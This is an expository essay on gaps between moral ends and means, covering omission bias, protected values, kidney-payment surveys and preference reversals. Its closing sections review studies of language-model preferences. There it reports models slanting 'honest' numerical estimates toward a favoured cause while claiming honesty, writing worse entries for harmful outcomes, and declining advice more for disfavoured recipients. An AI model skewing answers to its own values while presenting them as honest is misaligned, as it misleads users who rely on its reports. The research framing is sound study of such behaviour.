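Researchers measure this pattern by comparing different means to the same harm. In 1991 Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron described a tennis player who wants his opponent to eat something that will make him ill. In one version he recommends the food, and in another he says nothing while his opponent orders it. Many participants judged the recommendation to be worse, although the player's intention and the outcome were the same in both versions.

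In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevented it but sometimes killed. Someone who cared only about a child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many participants would accept the vaccine only if its risk was much lower. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) describes omission bias as robust in medical decisions.

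A general reluctance to interfere doesn't explain all of this. In an experiment reported in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, 22 percent of participants thought it acceptable to divert a trolley from one person towards another, so that one would die either way. When each track held a painting instead of a person, 60 percent accepted the switch. Switching gained nothing in either case, so people seem especially unwilling to choose a victim.

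Trolley cases cannot separate a moral constraint from a preference for inaction, because obeying the rule against killing always means doing nothing. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, suggest reversing the footbridge case. In the reversed case, the man is about to fall in front of the trolley, his fall would save the five, and a bystander could catch his arm. A bystander who feels bound to protect the man will catch him, while one who just prefers not to act will let him fall, and would also have refused to push him in the original case.

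Gawronski and Ng review studies that extend this idea to four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a hospital director decides whether to give an infected student a drug that will kill her but stop a virus from spreading. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in another. In the other two versions, the action would save the student but might spread the virus. Across the four versions, a person can choose according to the benefits, follow the rule about harming and helping, or favour inaction throughout.

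When Americans took such a test twice, a month apart, their sensitivity to benefits and to rules was stable, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84. Their preference for inaction was less stable, at 0.41, partly because the test measures it less precisely. The difference still gives some reason to think that consistent moral refusals come more from rules than from a dislike of acting.

### Concern for everyone and willingness to harm

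Someone who won't push a man off a footbridge to save five strangers may care little about the five, or may care a great deal and still reject the means. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures concern for strangers separately from acceptance of harmful means. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone equally. People rate nine statements from 1 to 7, and researchers have since given the same statements to language models.

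Five of the statements measure *impartial beneficence*, which is equal concern for everyone's welfare, including strangers'. One says people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, since they can be healthy with one. Another says it is wrong to keep money you don't need if a charity could do a lot of good with it. The other four measure acceptance of *instrumental harm*, which is harming some people as a means to a greater good. The harms include torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds, and using political oppression for a short time if nothing else would secure people's well-being.

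The researchers chose the statements by giving 77 candidates to 960 adults and looking for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. Scores on the final scale's two parts, impartial beneficence (concern for everyone) and instrumental harm (willingness to harm), were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04 in this sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282. In the second sample, 35 percent scored above the midpoint on impartial beneficence and 24 percent on instrumental harm. If the two scores were independent, about 27 percent of people would be above the midpoint on impartial beneficence but not on instrumental harm, and 8 percent would be above it on both.

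The scores also correlate with different traits. People with more empathy scored higher on impartial beneficence (a correlation of 0.33) and slightly lower on instrumental harm (−0.16). People with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm (0.30) but not clearly higher on beneficence. People who refuse to sacrifice one person therefore don't necessarily care less about the many. *Instrumental Harm and Impartial Beneficence Distinctively Frame Cognitive Representations* (Zoh, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports brain scans of 68 people in which the two attitudes were associated with patterns in different brain regions.

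The separation is only partial. When Kahane and colleagues asked about trolley-style cases, people who scored high on impartial beneficence also found the sacrifice somewhat less wrong. Among 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy, the correlation between the two scores was 0.75. Studying philosophy may push people to make their views coherent, or it may attract people whose views already are. The correlation was nearly as high among graduate students as among more senior philosophers, so any effect of training would have to come early.

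### Values people will not trade

A low score on instrumental harm doesn't show whether a person would still refuse if the stakes were much higher. In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca asked people whether acts such as destroying natural forests would be acceptable if they brought great enough benefits. Anyone who answered that no benefit could be great enough had what Baron and Spranca called a *protected value*. Such people often also said that the amount of damage made no difference to how wrong the act was.

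Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react when someone else makes the trade. In an experiment published in 2000, a hospital administrator had to choose between paying for an operation to save a child and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants were angry with an administrator who spent it on the other needs. They also thought worse of an administrator who saved the child after long thought than of one who did so immediately. Tetlock calls the values behind such reactions sacred. *Omission and Compromise* defines a sacred value as one that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, and so refuse even to compare with other things.

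Later questionnaires combine these approaches. In *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption*, participants read about bribes at work, rated how blameworthy and outrageous the bribes were, and said whether integrity was a value that nobody should sacrifice "no matter the benefits". In the experiment in *Do I care for you or for me*, people chose whether to help someone and then said whether any amount of money would change their decision. They were less likely to say it would when a protected value was at stake.

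People lose nothing by telling a researcher that they would never compromise. *Big Data in Insurance* notes that some people with protected values refuse any compromise while others set an extremely high threshold, and that a questionnaire can easily fail to distinguish the two groups. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people often abandoned absolute claims after trying to think of exceptions. Many protected values are probably strong opinions that their holders have never tested against an extreme case.

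### Paying kidney donors

A survey about a real policy can test such opinions by raising the benefit in steps. In 2018 about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and several thousand die each year before they get one. Some economists think paying donors would end the shortage, but every country except Iran forbids it.

*Paying for Kidneys* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) asked 2,666 Americans whether they would replace the current system with one that paid donors. Each participant considered one of eight versions, chosen at random, which differed in the amount ($30,000 or $100,000), the form of payment (cash or benefits such as tax credits and tuition vouchers) and who paid (a public agency or the patient).

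Participants voted on their version five times. In the first vote, they assumed it would produce 19,000 transplants a year, which is about the current number and half of what patients need. The number then rose in steps to 38,000, enough for everyone. The researchers told participants to treat each figure as the best available estimate, which left less room for the doubts about effectiveness that complicate surveys on carbon taxes and housing.

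Support rose from 57 percent when the plan produced no extra transplants to about 70 percent when it met the whole need. People who vote five times in a row may raise their support just to look consistent, so the researchers also ran a smaller survey in which each person saw only one figure. The effect of extra transplants was very similar. In the main survey, individual participants answered in very different ways:

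| Answers as the number of transplants rose | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| In favour every time | 46% |
| Opposed every time | 21% |
| Opposed at first, then in favour | 18% |
| In favour at first, then opposed | 4.5% |
| No clear pattern | 11% |

The 18 percent who changed their minds were weighing their objection against the plan's benefits. Almost 40 percent of them switched at the first increase, while 15 percent held out until the plan met the whole need. The responses of the 21 percent who never changed their minds are harder to interpret.

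Suppose a voter values each extra thousand transplants at 1. If her objection to payment weighs 8, she will switch once the plan would produce more than 8,000 extra transplants. If it weighs 25, she will refuse at every step of the survey, where the largest gain is 19,000, though she would accept a plan that produced 26,000. A voter with an absolute constraint would also refuse at every step, so the survey can't distinguish between the two. Asking how strongly people oppose the plan at each step would help, because a voter who weighs her objection against the gain should oppose the plan less strongly as the gain grows, even if she never switches.

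Who paid made a large difference:

| Support for the plan | No extra transplants | Enough for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Public agency pays | 64% | 77% |
| Patient pays | 49% | 63% |

A plan in which patients paid and the shortage ended was about as popular as one in which an agency paid and nobody gained a kidney. The share of respondents who opposed a plan every time they were asked ranged from 10 percent, when an agency gave $30,000 in benefits, to 30 percent, when the patient gave $100,000 in benefits. Someone with a constraint against all payment would oppose any version, so at most about a tenth of Americans have such a constraint. The other firm opponents must object to something about a particular plan.

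Half of the participants also rated the plans on six moral principles, including exploitation, human dignity and fairness. The main reason for opposing payment by patients was that it would be unfair to patients, presumably because the rich could more easily afford a kidney. This objection is at least partly about who gets the kidneys, so some people who call a policy immoral are criticising its results as well as its means.

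Constraints still seem to explain part of the refusal. People who rejected killing one person to save others were more likely to oppose payment whatever the gain. One question described a crew trapped in a sunken submarine, where the rest could survive only if someone opened a hatch that would kill one of them.

The researchers also tested whether people would give up money for their views. They offered participants $1 in exchange for permission to donate another dollar to a foundation that supports compensating donors. Among the firm opponents, 21 percent agreed, compared with 43 percent of everyone else. A dollar is a small sacrifice, and most of the others also turned down the offer, but the difference suggests that the firm opponents were sincere.

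### The dispute over whether refusal is a bias

Consequentialists hold that only an act's results make it right or wrong, and some of them regard refusals like these as a bias. Greene (2016) supports this view with an argument about trolley cases that runs roughly as follows:

1. People object more to a killing if the killer pushes the victim.
2. Pushing makes no moral difference in itself. If a friend phoned from the tracks to ask what to do, you wouldn't say that it depended on whether he would have to push someone or could use a switch.
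3. A judgement that depends on something morally irrelevant is unreliable.
4. People's refusal to push the man is therefore poor evidence that it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, and few people would dispute the second. But if pushing is irrelevant, that shows only that people should judge similar cases alike, which they could also do by refusing to divert the trolley. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson concluded in 2008 that diverting it is wrong. The argument also does not account for the smaller effect that Feltz and May found without bodily contact. They suggest that contact may help people notice that a harm is a means, much as having your eyes open helps you see that something is red. Greene replies that the distinction between means and side effects is also suspect once psychologists have explained where it comes from.

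Consequentialists have a better case with vaccines. The same child faces the risks of both the disease and the vaccine, and nobody uses the child for anyone else's benefit. A parent who refuses the vaccine when it is the safer option makes the child more likely to die and protects no one. Someone who believes in constraints can agree that this is a mistake, because a rule against using people doesn't apply here. The word "bias" is therefore much easier to defend for a general preference for omission than for a refusal to harm one person for the sake of others.

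People on the other side argue that how someone achieves a result is part of what there is to judge:

1. Each person has a claim that others not use her as a means to their ends.
2. Benefits to other people do not cancel that claim.
3. A policy can violate the claim and still produce the best overall result.
4. Someone can therefore want the result and reject the policy without contradicting herself.

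Consequentialists have a powerful objection to the second premise. If using a person is so terrible, then it should be right to use one person to prevent five others from being used. Someone who refuses allows more of what she condemns. Defenders of constraints answer that a constraint limits what each person may do and doesn't require her to minimise the total number of violations. Promises work similarly. Most people think you should keep your promise to a friend even if breaking it would lead two strangers to keep theirs.

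Many defenders of constraints also accept that a constraint can give way to prevent a catastrophe, as Kahane and colleagues point out. Consequentialists may say that this turns the constraint into a very strong reason against the act, which enough good can outweigh. The two still differ when too little is at stake for the constraint to give way. Saving a few more lives would then make the act easier to justify if there were only a strong reason against it, but would make no difference if a constraint forbade it.

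In the kidney case, opponents of payment have to explain whose rights payment violates, since the donor agrees to the operation and receives the money. Some answer that poor people would have little real choice. That objection depends on the details of the plan and should weaken if the law allows only financially secure people to sell a kidney. Others say that selling a part of the body violates human dignity even when the seller is rich and glad to do it. No change to the plan can meet that objection, and its defenders have to maintain it even though some patients will die without a transplant.

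## Rankings that change with the way the question is asked

In the survey on paying kidney donors, participants gave the same kind of answer every time, a vote for or against a plan, while the researchers changed what the plan would achieve. Evidence of a means-ends gap is rarely that tidy. Usually a researcher asks how much an outcome matters and then asks about a policy in some other form. Psychologists have known since 1971 that changing the form of a question can be enough to turn a person's ranking upside down, even when the options are two simple bets:

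| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | +$3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | +$3.94 |

Given a choice between a safe bet and a long shot, many people would rather play the safe bet. But when they own a ticket for each and have to name their lowest selling prices, the same people often ask more for the long shot. This is a preference reversal. The two answers conflict because someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot.

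### How often people reverse

The bets come from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). In the paper's first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in several such pairs and, about an hour later, put a selling price on each bet separately. In the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed, the students chose the safe bet about half the time. In 83 percent of those cases, they then asked more for the long shot. They made the opposite reversal, asking more for the safe bet, in only 6 percent of the cases where they had chosen the long shot.

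Carelessness can't explain such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which a student prefers the safe bet with probability p but sometimes slips when choosing or naming a price. They showed that the frequencies of the four possible pairs of answers then determine p(1 − p), however often students slip. That product can't exceed 0.25, but their data gave 0.295. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them.

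The size of the effect depended on whether people named a buying price or a selling price. When 66 other students named the most they would pay for each bet, they reversed in the expected direction in 51 percent of the possible cases and in the opposite direction in 27 percent. People generally ask more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it, and high selling prices for long shots produced most of the reversals in the first experiment.

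No money was at stake in either experiment. In a third, 14 students played the bets for real after long instructions explaining why it was in their interest to state honest prices. They still reversed their preference in 56 percent of the cases where they chose the safe bet. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same behaviour among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including on bets that lose money on average.

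One of the 14 students chose a safe bet over a long shot three times. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript, his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy the safe bet back for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could start again.

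Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students whose rankings had reversed and pressed them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion, and three more after hearing how trading on their answers would drain their points. Two refused, insisting that both answers expressed their true feelings. The interviewers pushed hard, so the nine revisions are weaker evidence of a mistake than the ones Nielsen and Rehbeck obtained by showing people their contradictions.

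Economic theory assumes that people's choices and the prices they name reflect the same preference, so economists had good reason to want the result to be wrong. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed possible flaws, such as weak incentives, confusing instructions and suspicion of psychologists, and tried to remove them, but the reversals remained. When students chose the safe bet, their prices reversed that choice 56 percent of the time without real incentives and 70 percent of the time with them. This doesn't clearly show that incentives made reversals more common, because the rate also depends on how often people choose the safe bet.

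### Sorting the causes

A reversal could mean that someone prices one of the bets badly, or that her preferences run in a circle. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by adding a sum of money between the two prices. Take the student who asked 550 for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet, and offer him a choice between each bet and 500 points for certain. His answers would show what had gone wrong:

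| Long shot or 500? | Safe bet or 500? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | He overpriced the long shot | 66% |
| 500 | Safe bet | He mispriced both | 18% |
| Long shot | Safe bet | He underpriced the safe bet | 6% |
| Long shot | 500 | His preferences run in a circle | 10% |

In the last row he prefers the long shot to 500, 500 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. Circular preferences like this accounted for only a tenth of reversals, although some economists had hoped to explain reversals with theories that allow them. Overpricing of the long shot contributed to 84 percent of reversals.

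### Why prices and choices disagree

A bet's price and its prize are both amounts of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. Suppose someone starts at the prize and subtracts only three quarters of the difference between it and the bet's average value. For the safe bet, the difference is 5 cents, so she names a price of $3.96, about 1 cent too high. For the long shot, the difference is $12.06, so she names just under $7, about $3 too high. The students in the first experiment overpriced long shots by an average of $3.56.

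The results on buying prices support this account. Across 49 pairs of bets, people were more likely to price the long shot higher when its prize exceeded the safe bet's by more (a correlation of 0.55), but the difference in prizes did not predict which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses strongly predicted choices but had no effect on prices. One student who had overpriced a long shot explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing but only at the points when naming a price.

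Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman use the term *scale compatibility* for this tendency to give a feature more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. They found that it applies to delayed payments as well as gambles. When people were offered pairs such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, they chose the earlier payment 74 percent of the time but put a higher present price on the later one 75 percent of the time.

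Choosing has a distortion of its own. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road-safety programmes for a country where about 600 people die in traffic accidents each year:

| | Deaths a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

Two thirds of the people who chose between the two programmes took X, which saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more. Other participants did a *matching* task, in which one of the four numbers was missing and they filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who answers that X would be as good as Y if it cost $40 million implies that she prefers Y when X costs $55 million. The matching answers implied that only 4 percent preferred X.

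People choosing X can justify it by saying that it saves more lives, without doing any arithmetic. People filling in the blank have to decide how much money a life is worth, and nearly everyone settled on less than $614,000, the value at which the two programmes are equally good. The attribute that people see as most important therefore counts for more in choosing than in matching, a pattern known as the *prominence effect*.

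*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the finding to other kinds of answer. The more important attribute had the most influence when people made choices or judged how strongly they preferred one option, less when they gave ratings, and the least when they did matching or gave money values. So a survey that asks for a rating on one question and a choice on another probably also changes how much weight people give each attribute.

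The effect can also be measured in a single person, who adjusts two options until they seem equally good and later chooses between them. If she applied the same trade-offs both times, she would have no reason to favour either option. Slovic found in 1975 that people consistently favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, applied this design to eight medical dilemmas, asking, for instance, how many men one project would have to save to be as attractive as another that saved women.

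### When the options are hard to compare

On both of these accounts, people weigh the same facts differently in different tasks. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose instead that people have one underlying preference and find some comparisons too hard to make accurately. Consider three phone plans:

| | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $11.00 | $3.45 |
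| Plan B | $10.95 | $4.45 |
| Plan C | $32.00 | $1.60 |

Plan A is better than Plan B for anyone who uses more than a twentieth of a gigabyte, which takes no effort to see. Choosing between B and C requires a calculation. C is cheaper only for someone who uses more than about 7.4 gigabytes a month. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the ease of a comparison grows with

|v(x) − v(y)| / d(x, y)

where v is the value of an option to the person choosing and d measures how much the two options differ in their features. A large difference in value makes a comparison easier, and large differences in features that pull in opposite directions make it harder. It is easiest of all when one option is at least as good in every respect.

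In a direct choice between two bets, difficulty makes answers more erratic without pushing them in either direction, but it can bias the prices people set. Suppose someone has to mark her selling price for each bet on a list running from $0 to $16. The safe bet is almost the same as a certain $4, so she prices it accurately. The long shot doesn't resemble any certain sum, and if she is unsure where it belongs, her answer drifts towards $8, the middle of the list. She then overprices the long shot even if she slightly prefers the safe bet and will usually choose it.

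This account predicts that reversals depend on the units in which people answer. Shubatt and Yang first reproduced the usual reversals with lotteries and found matching ones with delayed payments. They then had people value the lotteries by stating a chance of winning a fixed prize, and the delayed payments by stating a length of time. In both cases the overall tendency to reverse disappeared. Collins and James (2015) reached a similar result for lotteries. They accounted for the reversals by having people answer in probabilities and allowing for random choice.

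Scale compatibility could explain much of this too, since a question about probabilities no longer draws attention to the money. The better evidence for comparison difficulty comes from experiments that didn't ask people to name a price. People sometimes faced the same choice twice, and they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the hardest comparisons than on the easiest. This held for lotteries, delayed payments and goods with several features, so difficulty seems to make people's answers less consistent, though it may not be the only cause of reversals.

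The dispute affects how to interpret inconsistent answers. If Shubatt and Yang are right, a person can reverse her answer while having a stable preference that one of the questions measures badly. If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right, she may have no ranking until asked for one, and the form of the question helps create it.

### Rating an end and choosing a means

"How important is it to reduce emissions?" asks about one thing, on its own. A vote on a carbon tax asks a driver to set lower emissions against dearer petrol. She can answer the first question without knowing how much money a tonne of carbon is worth to her, but the second depends on it. If she has never settled on a figure, she may decide by whatever comes to mind first, such as her last fuel bill. She would then show a means-ends gap with no settled preference behind either answer. (On the threshold account, by contrast, a single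 settled attitude produces both.)

Studies of environmental goods show that people's rankings can change depending on whether they judge causes separately or together. Daniel Kahneman and Ilana Ritov reported in 1994 that people who saw only one cause offered somewhat more money to protect threatened dolphins than to provide skin-cancer checks for farm workers. When people saw both causes together, most favoured the farm workers. A person thinking only about dolphins compares them with other animals, and dolphins rank high among animals. She has no reason to consider whether animals matter more than people until she also sees the farm workers' cause.

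Julie Irwin and colleagues (1993) found that people tended to favour cleaner air when choosing between it and better consumer goods, but the consumer goods did better when people said how much they would pay for each improvement. This reversal fits scale compatibility, because people are used to valuing a camera in money but not clean air. It also fits the prominence effect, because most people would call clean air the more important of the two.

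That result makes it harder to explain opposition to climate policy by the prominence effect. If people regard the environment as more important than their spending, the effect should make them more willing to vote for a carbon tax than their own trade-offs would justify. It can explain a vote against the tax only if cost is more prominent to the voter than the climate. The explanation therefore requires separate evidence of which attribute is prominent, because without it the effect could account for any vote.

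### Foreign lives and national security

Slovic has applied the prominence effect to governments that condemn genocide and do little to stop it. In the essay *When (In)Action Speaks Louder Than Words* (2015), he argued that such governments hold humanitarian values sincerely but systematically undervalue them when they decide. The argument runs as follows:

1. American leaders and the American public strongly support saving foreign lives in the abstract.
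2. When leaders decide whether to intervene, saving those lives conflicts with national security.
3. Leaders have no agreed rate at which to exchange one for the other, so they choose the option that is better on the attribute they can most easily defend.
4. That attribute is security, so they stay out, even when the number of lives at stake is enormous.

In *Countering the Prominence Effect*, Delaney and Slovic (2019) describe the general problem as a difference between the values people state and the values their decisions reveal. A leader may know that foreign civilians and her own soldiers both matter greatly but have no sense of how many soldiers she should put at risk to protect a given number of civilians.

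Slovic, as quoted by Rowell and Wexler, asks, "Why can't sheer numbers, once great enough, tip the scales", at least towards measures short of sending troops? Some number of deaths should be enough if leaders are weighing lives against security, but no number will be if they decide on security alone whenever the two conflict. A person with a moral constraint also holds firm whatever the numbers, so some of the kidney survey's firm opponents could have been following the most prominent consideration and had no rule against payment.

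The argument is plausible, but the history of genocide offers weak support for it. A president who refuses to intervene may expect heavy casualties, doubt that troops would help, or think it wrong to invade a country that has not attacked her own. She may also never have valued foreign lives as highly as her speeches implied. Any of these reasons would produce the same record of inaction. Gregory and Slovic, in *Decision Making to Prevent Genocide*, accept that beliefs about whether an intervention would work influence these decisions. Slovic, Gregory and colleagues write only that the prominence effect "may underlie" the difference between what leaders say and do.

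Laboratory experiments can test the hypothesis more directly, and Slovic's essay cites some. They also examine remedies such as decision analysis, in which people list their objectives and set explicit trade-offs before comparing options. If leaders who did this became more willing to intervene, with the same costs and expected results, that would be good evidence for the prominence effect, because a leader who cared little about foreign lives would have no reason to change her mind. In her reply to Slovic, *Valuing Foreign Lives in Genocides and Mass Atrocities*, the law professor Lesley Wexler considers whether legal institutions, including a new American government board for preventing atrocities, could force leaders to weigh their options this way.

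The same explanation is easy to apply too broadly. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Prominence Effect* gives the example of someone who worries about fossil fuels but flies across the country to a meeting she could attend by video. She may be following the more pressing need of the moment, but she may equally have judged, correctly, that one passenger makes almost no difference to the climate and that the meeting will go better in person.

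### Using the same question for both

Preference reversals between bets show that the way a question is asked can change a ranking, but not that people are inconsistent about ends and means, because neither bet is a means to what the other provides. Similarly, a voter who calls lower emissions important but rejects a carbon tax has not reversed a preference. A reversal requires two conflicting rankings of the same pair, and she has judged two different things once each.

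A study has to ask about the end and the means in the same way to rule out the form of the question as the cause of a gap. Suppose a tenant rates lower rents at 9 out of 10 and then votes against a building plan. A researcher could instead have her choose first between 10 percent lower rents and 10 percent lower local taxes, and then between a building plan that would lower rents by that amount and a policy that would lower taxes by that amount. If she picks lower rents and then the tax policy, the difference between rating and choosing can't be the reason. She may dislike the buildings, disbelieve the forecast or object to the means. The researcher could also have other people rate all four options to see whether the gap appears under both forms of question. Tests of language models need the same control, since the models' valuations can be inconsistent too.

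Few of the human findings meet this standard. Elmendorf and colleagues asked residents which way they wanted prices to move and, separately, whether they supported particular housing policies. The contrast between people's willingness to pay for climate action and their weak support for carbon taxes comes from two different surveys. Rajasekar and colleagues used principle and policy scales that matched only at their endpoints.

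Other studies keep the question format constant but don't compare an end with a means. Awad and colleagues asked for the same kind of judgement on the switch and footbridge cases, so a change in format can't explain the difference in approval. But both cases are means to the same rescue. The kidney survey compared versions of a plan, without asking people separately how much they valued ending the shortage. Prothro and Grigg used one format throughout, but most of their concrete cases were instances of a principle, not means to it.

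Dixon, Durrheim and Tredoux's South African survey comes closest, because it measured opposition to both the principles and the policies meant to implement them. The gap between the two was much larger among white respondents than among Black respondents, although both groups heard the same questions. Question format alone should have affected both groups roughly equally, so it probably can't explain most of the gap among white respondents.

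## Whether language models show similar gaps

A language model will answer thousands of questions in the same format, far more than a survey respondent would tolerate. Researchers could therefore compare its views of ends and means using the same form of question for both, but few have done so directly. Most have asked models to choose between outcomes, and some have then checked whether those choices predict the models' other behavior.

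### How researchers score a model's preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and told them to reply only with the letter of the one they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then used each model's choices to fit a score for each outcome, called its *elicited utility*.

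The method assumes that an outcome's score varies from one answer to the next, around a mean μ and with a variance σ². The chance that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84 percent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the choices, and the researchers then check the scores against pairs they had set aside.

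If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can predict all three choices, so accurate predictions mean that the choices are fairly consistent. The scores predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and in the largest models fewer than 1 percent of sampled trios of outcomes formed such a cycle. But the scores summarise answers to only one kind of question, and they don't show whether a model would act to bring about an outcome it ranks highly.

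### Steps towards an outcome

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value a step for the outcomes it makes likely. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two endings, and gave each starting state a probability of leading to each ending. Suppose a city that approves a building plan has a 70 percent chance of lower rents, and a city that rejects it has a 20 percent chance. If a model scores lower rents at 1 and unchanged rents at 0, and values the plan only for its effect on rents, it should score approval at 0.7 and rejection at 0.2. A model that scored approval below rejection would have a means-ends gap.

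The larger the model, the more closely its scores for the starting states matched their value as steps. The match disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. This is some evidence against a general means-ends gap in large models. But a model could produce the same results by giving high scores to anything that sounds good, because good starts usually lead to good endings, and the match would also disappear with unrealistic probabilities.

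The test also leaves out most of what makes people oppose a policy. Each starting state describes the world, and the model doesn't have to judge an act, give anything up or wrong anyone to reach it. The results measure overall fit, so a model could do well even if it reversed the order in a few of the 20 scenarios.

### Promising a model an outcome it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They first scored the preferences of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Some outcomes involved saving a certain number of people or animals, which varied by religion, country or species. The rest were political policies. The scores correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices the researchers had set aside.

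Each model then wrote entries for a writing competition. Each entry was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In each pair, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two entries without seeing the promises, and the majority decided the result. Of 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner and the rest were ties.

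Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell:

| What differed between the two prompts | Wins for the entry named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard or no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
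| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome did no better than chance and gave no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The instruction to try hard worked in 25 of them. It made failure reports about 66 words longer on average and translations more fluent, while the preferred outcome did not reliably change any measured feature. The interval in the first row is consistent with the preferred outcome having a small effect, but only about a seventh as large as that of the instruction.

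The models had room to improve, because their entries for preferred outcomes did no better than ordinary entries, and entries written with the instruction easily beat ordinary ones. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. Larger differences in utility did not reliably lead to more wins. The tenth of pairs with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3 percent, but this could reflect worse writing for the policies that models ranked lowest, such as a nationwide abortion ban.

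That explanation would fit the last row of the table. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and they removed refusals before judging. The remaining entries were worse than those written with nothing at stake, so a promised outcome can affect a model's writing if the outcome is bad enough.

This experiment measures motivation, not support for a policy. Nobody asked the models whether the sponsor should fund the outcome. The tenant who opposes the building plan has rejected a means, but a model that writes an ordinary essay for a cause it ranks highly hasn't rejected anything. It is more like the students who intended to exercise and didn't, except that the model never stated an intention. The study also has no human comparison, and people might write much the same essay whichever charity stood to gain.

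### Preferences that do reach behaviour

Other experiments have found that a model's preferences predict what it does. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five frontier models ranked 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to give to. The models' advice closely matched their own rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

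Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I choose?" are nearly the same question. The refusals are more informative, because declining to give advice is different from repeating a ranking. Models often declined, and they did so more often when they ranked the recipients low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. But the lowest-ranked recipients may also have been the most controversial, and models may refuse to discuss controversial organisations whether or not they dislike them.

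Slama and colleagues then promised donations for correct answers to reading questions, and the effect nearly vanished. Two models were slightly more accurate when the donation would go to a recipient they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no relationship. One of the two more accurate models scored 88.9 percent for its least preferred recipients and 89.5 percent for its most preferred. Longer tasks that required web searches or hacking showed no effect, although that part of the study was too small to detect a slight effect.

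*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. The researchers asked models for their most accurate estimate of odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In half the prompts, the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would send money to the good cause half the time.

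Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58 percent of the time. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated that there were 54 million giraffe spots, but the good cause would benefit only if the estimate was below 40 million. The model then lowered its guess for spots per giraffe until the total reached 36 million, while calling the estimate honest throughout its reasoning. Qwen models often said openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

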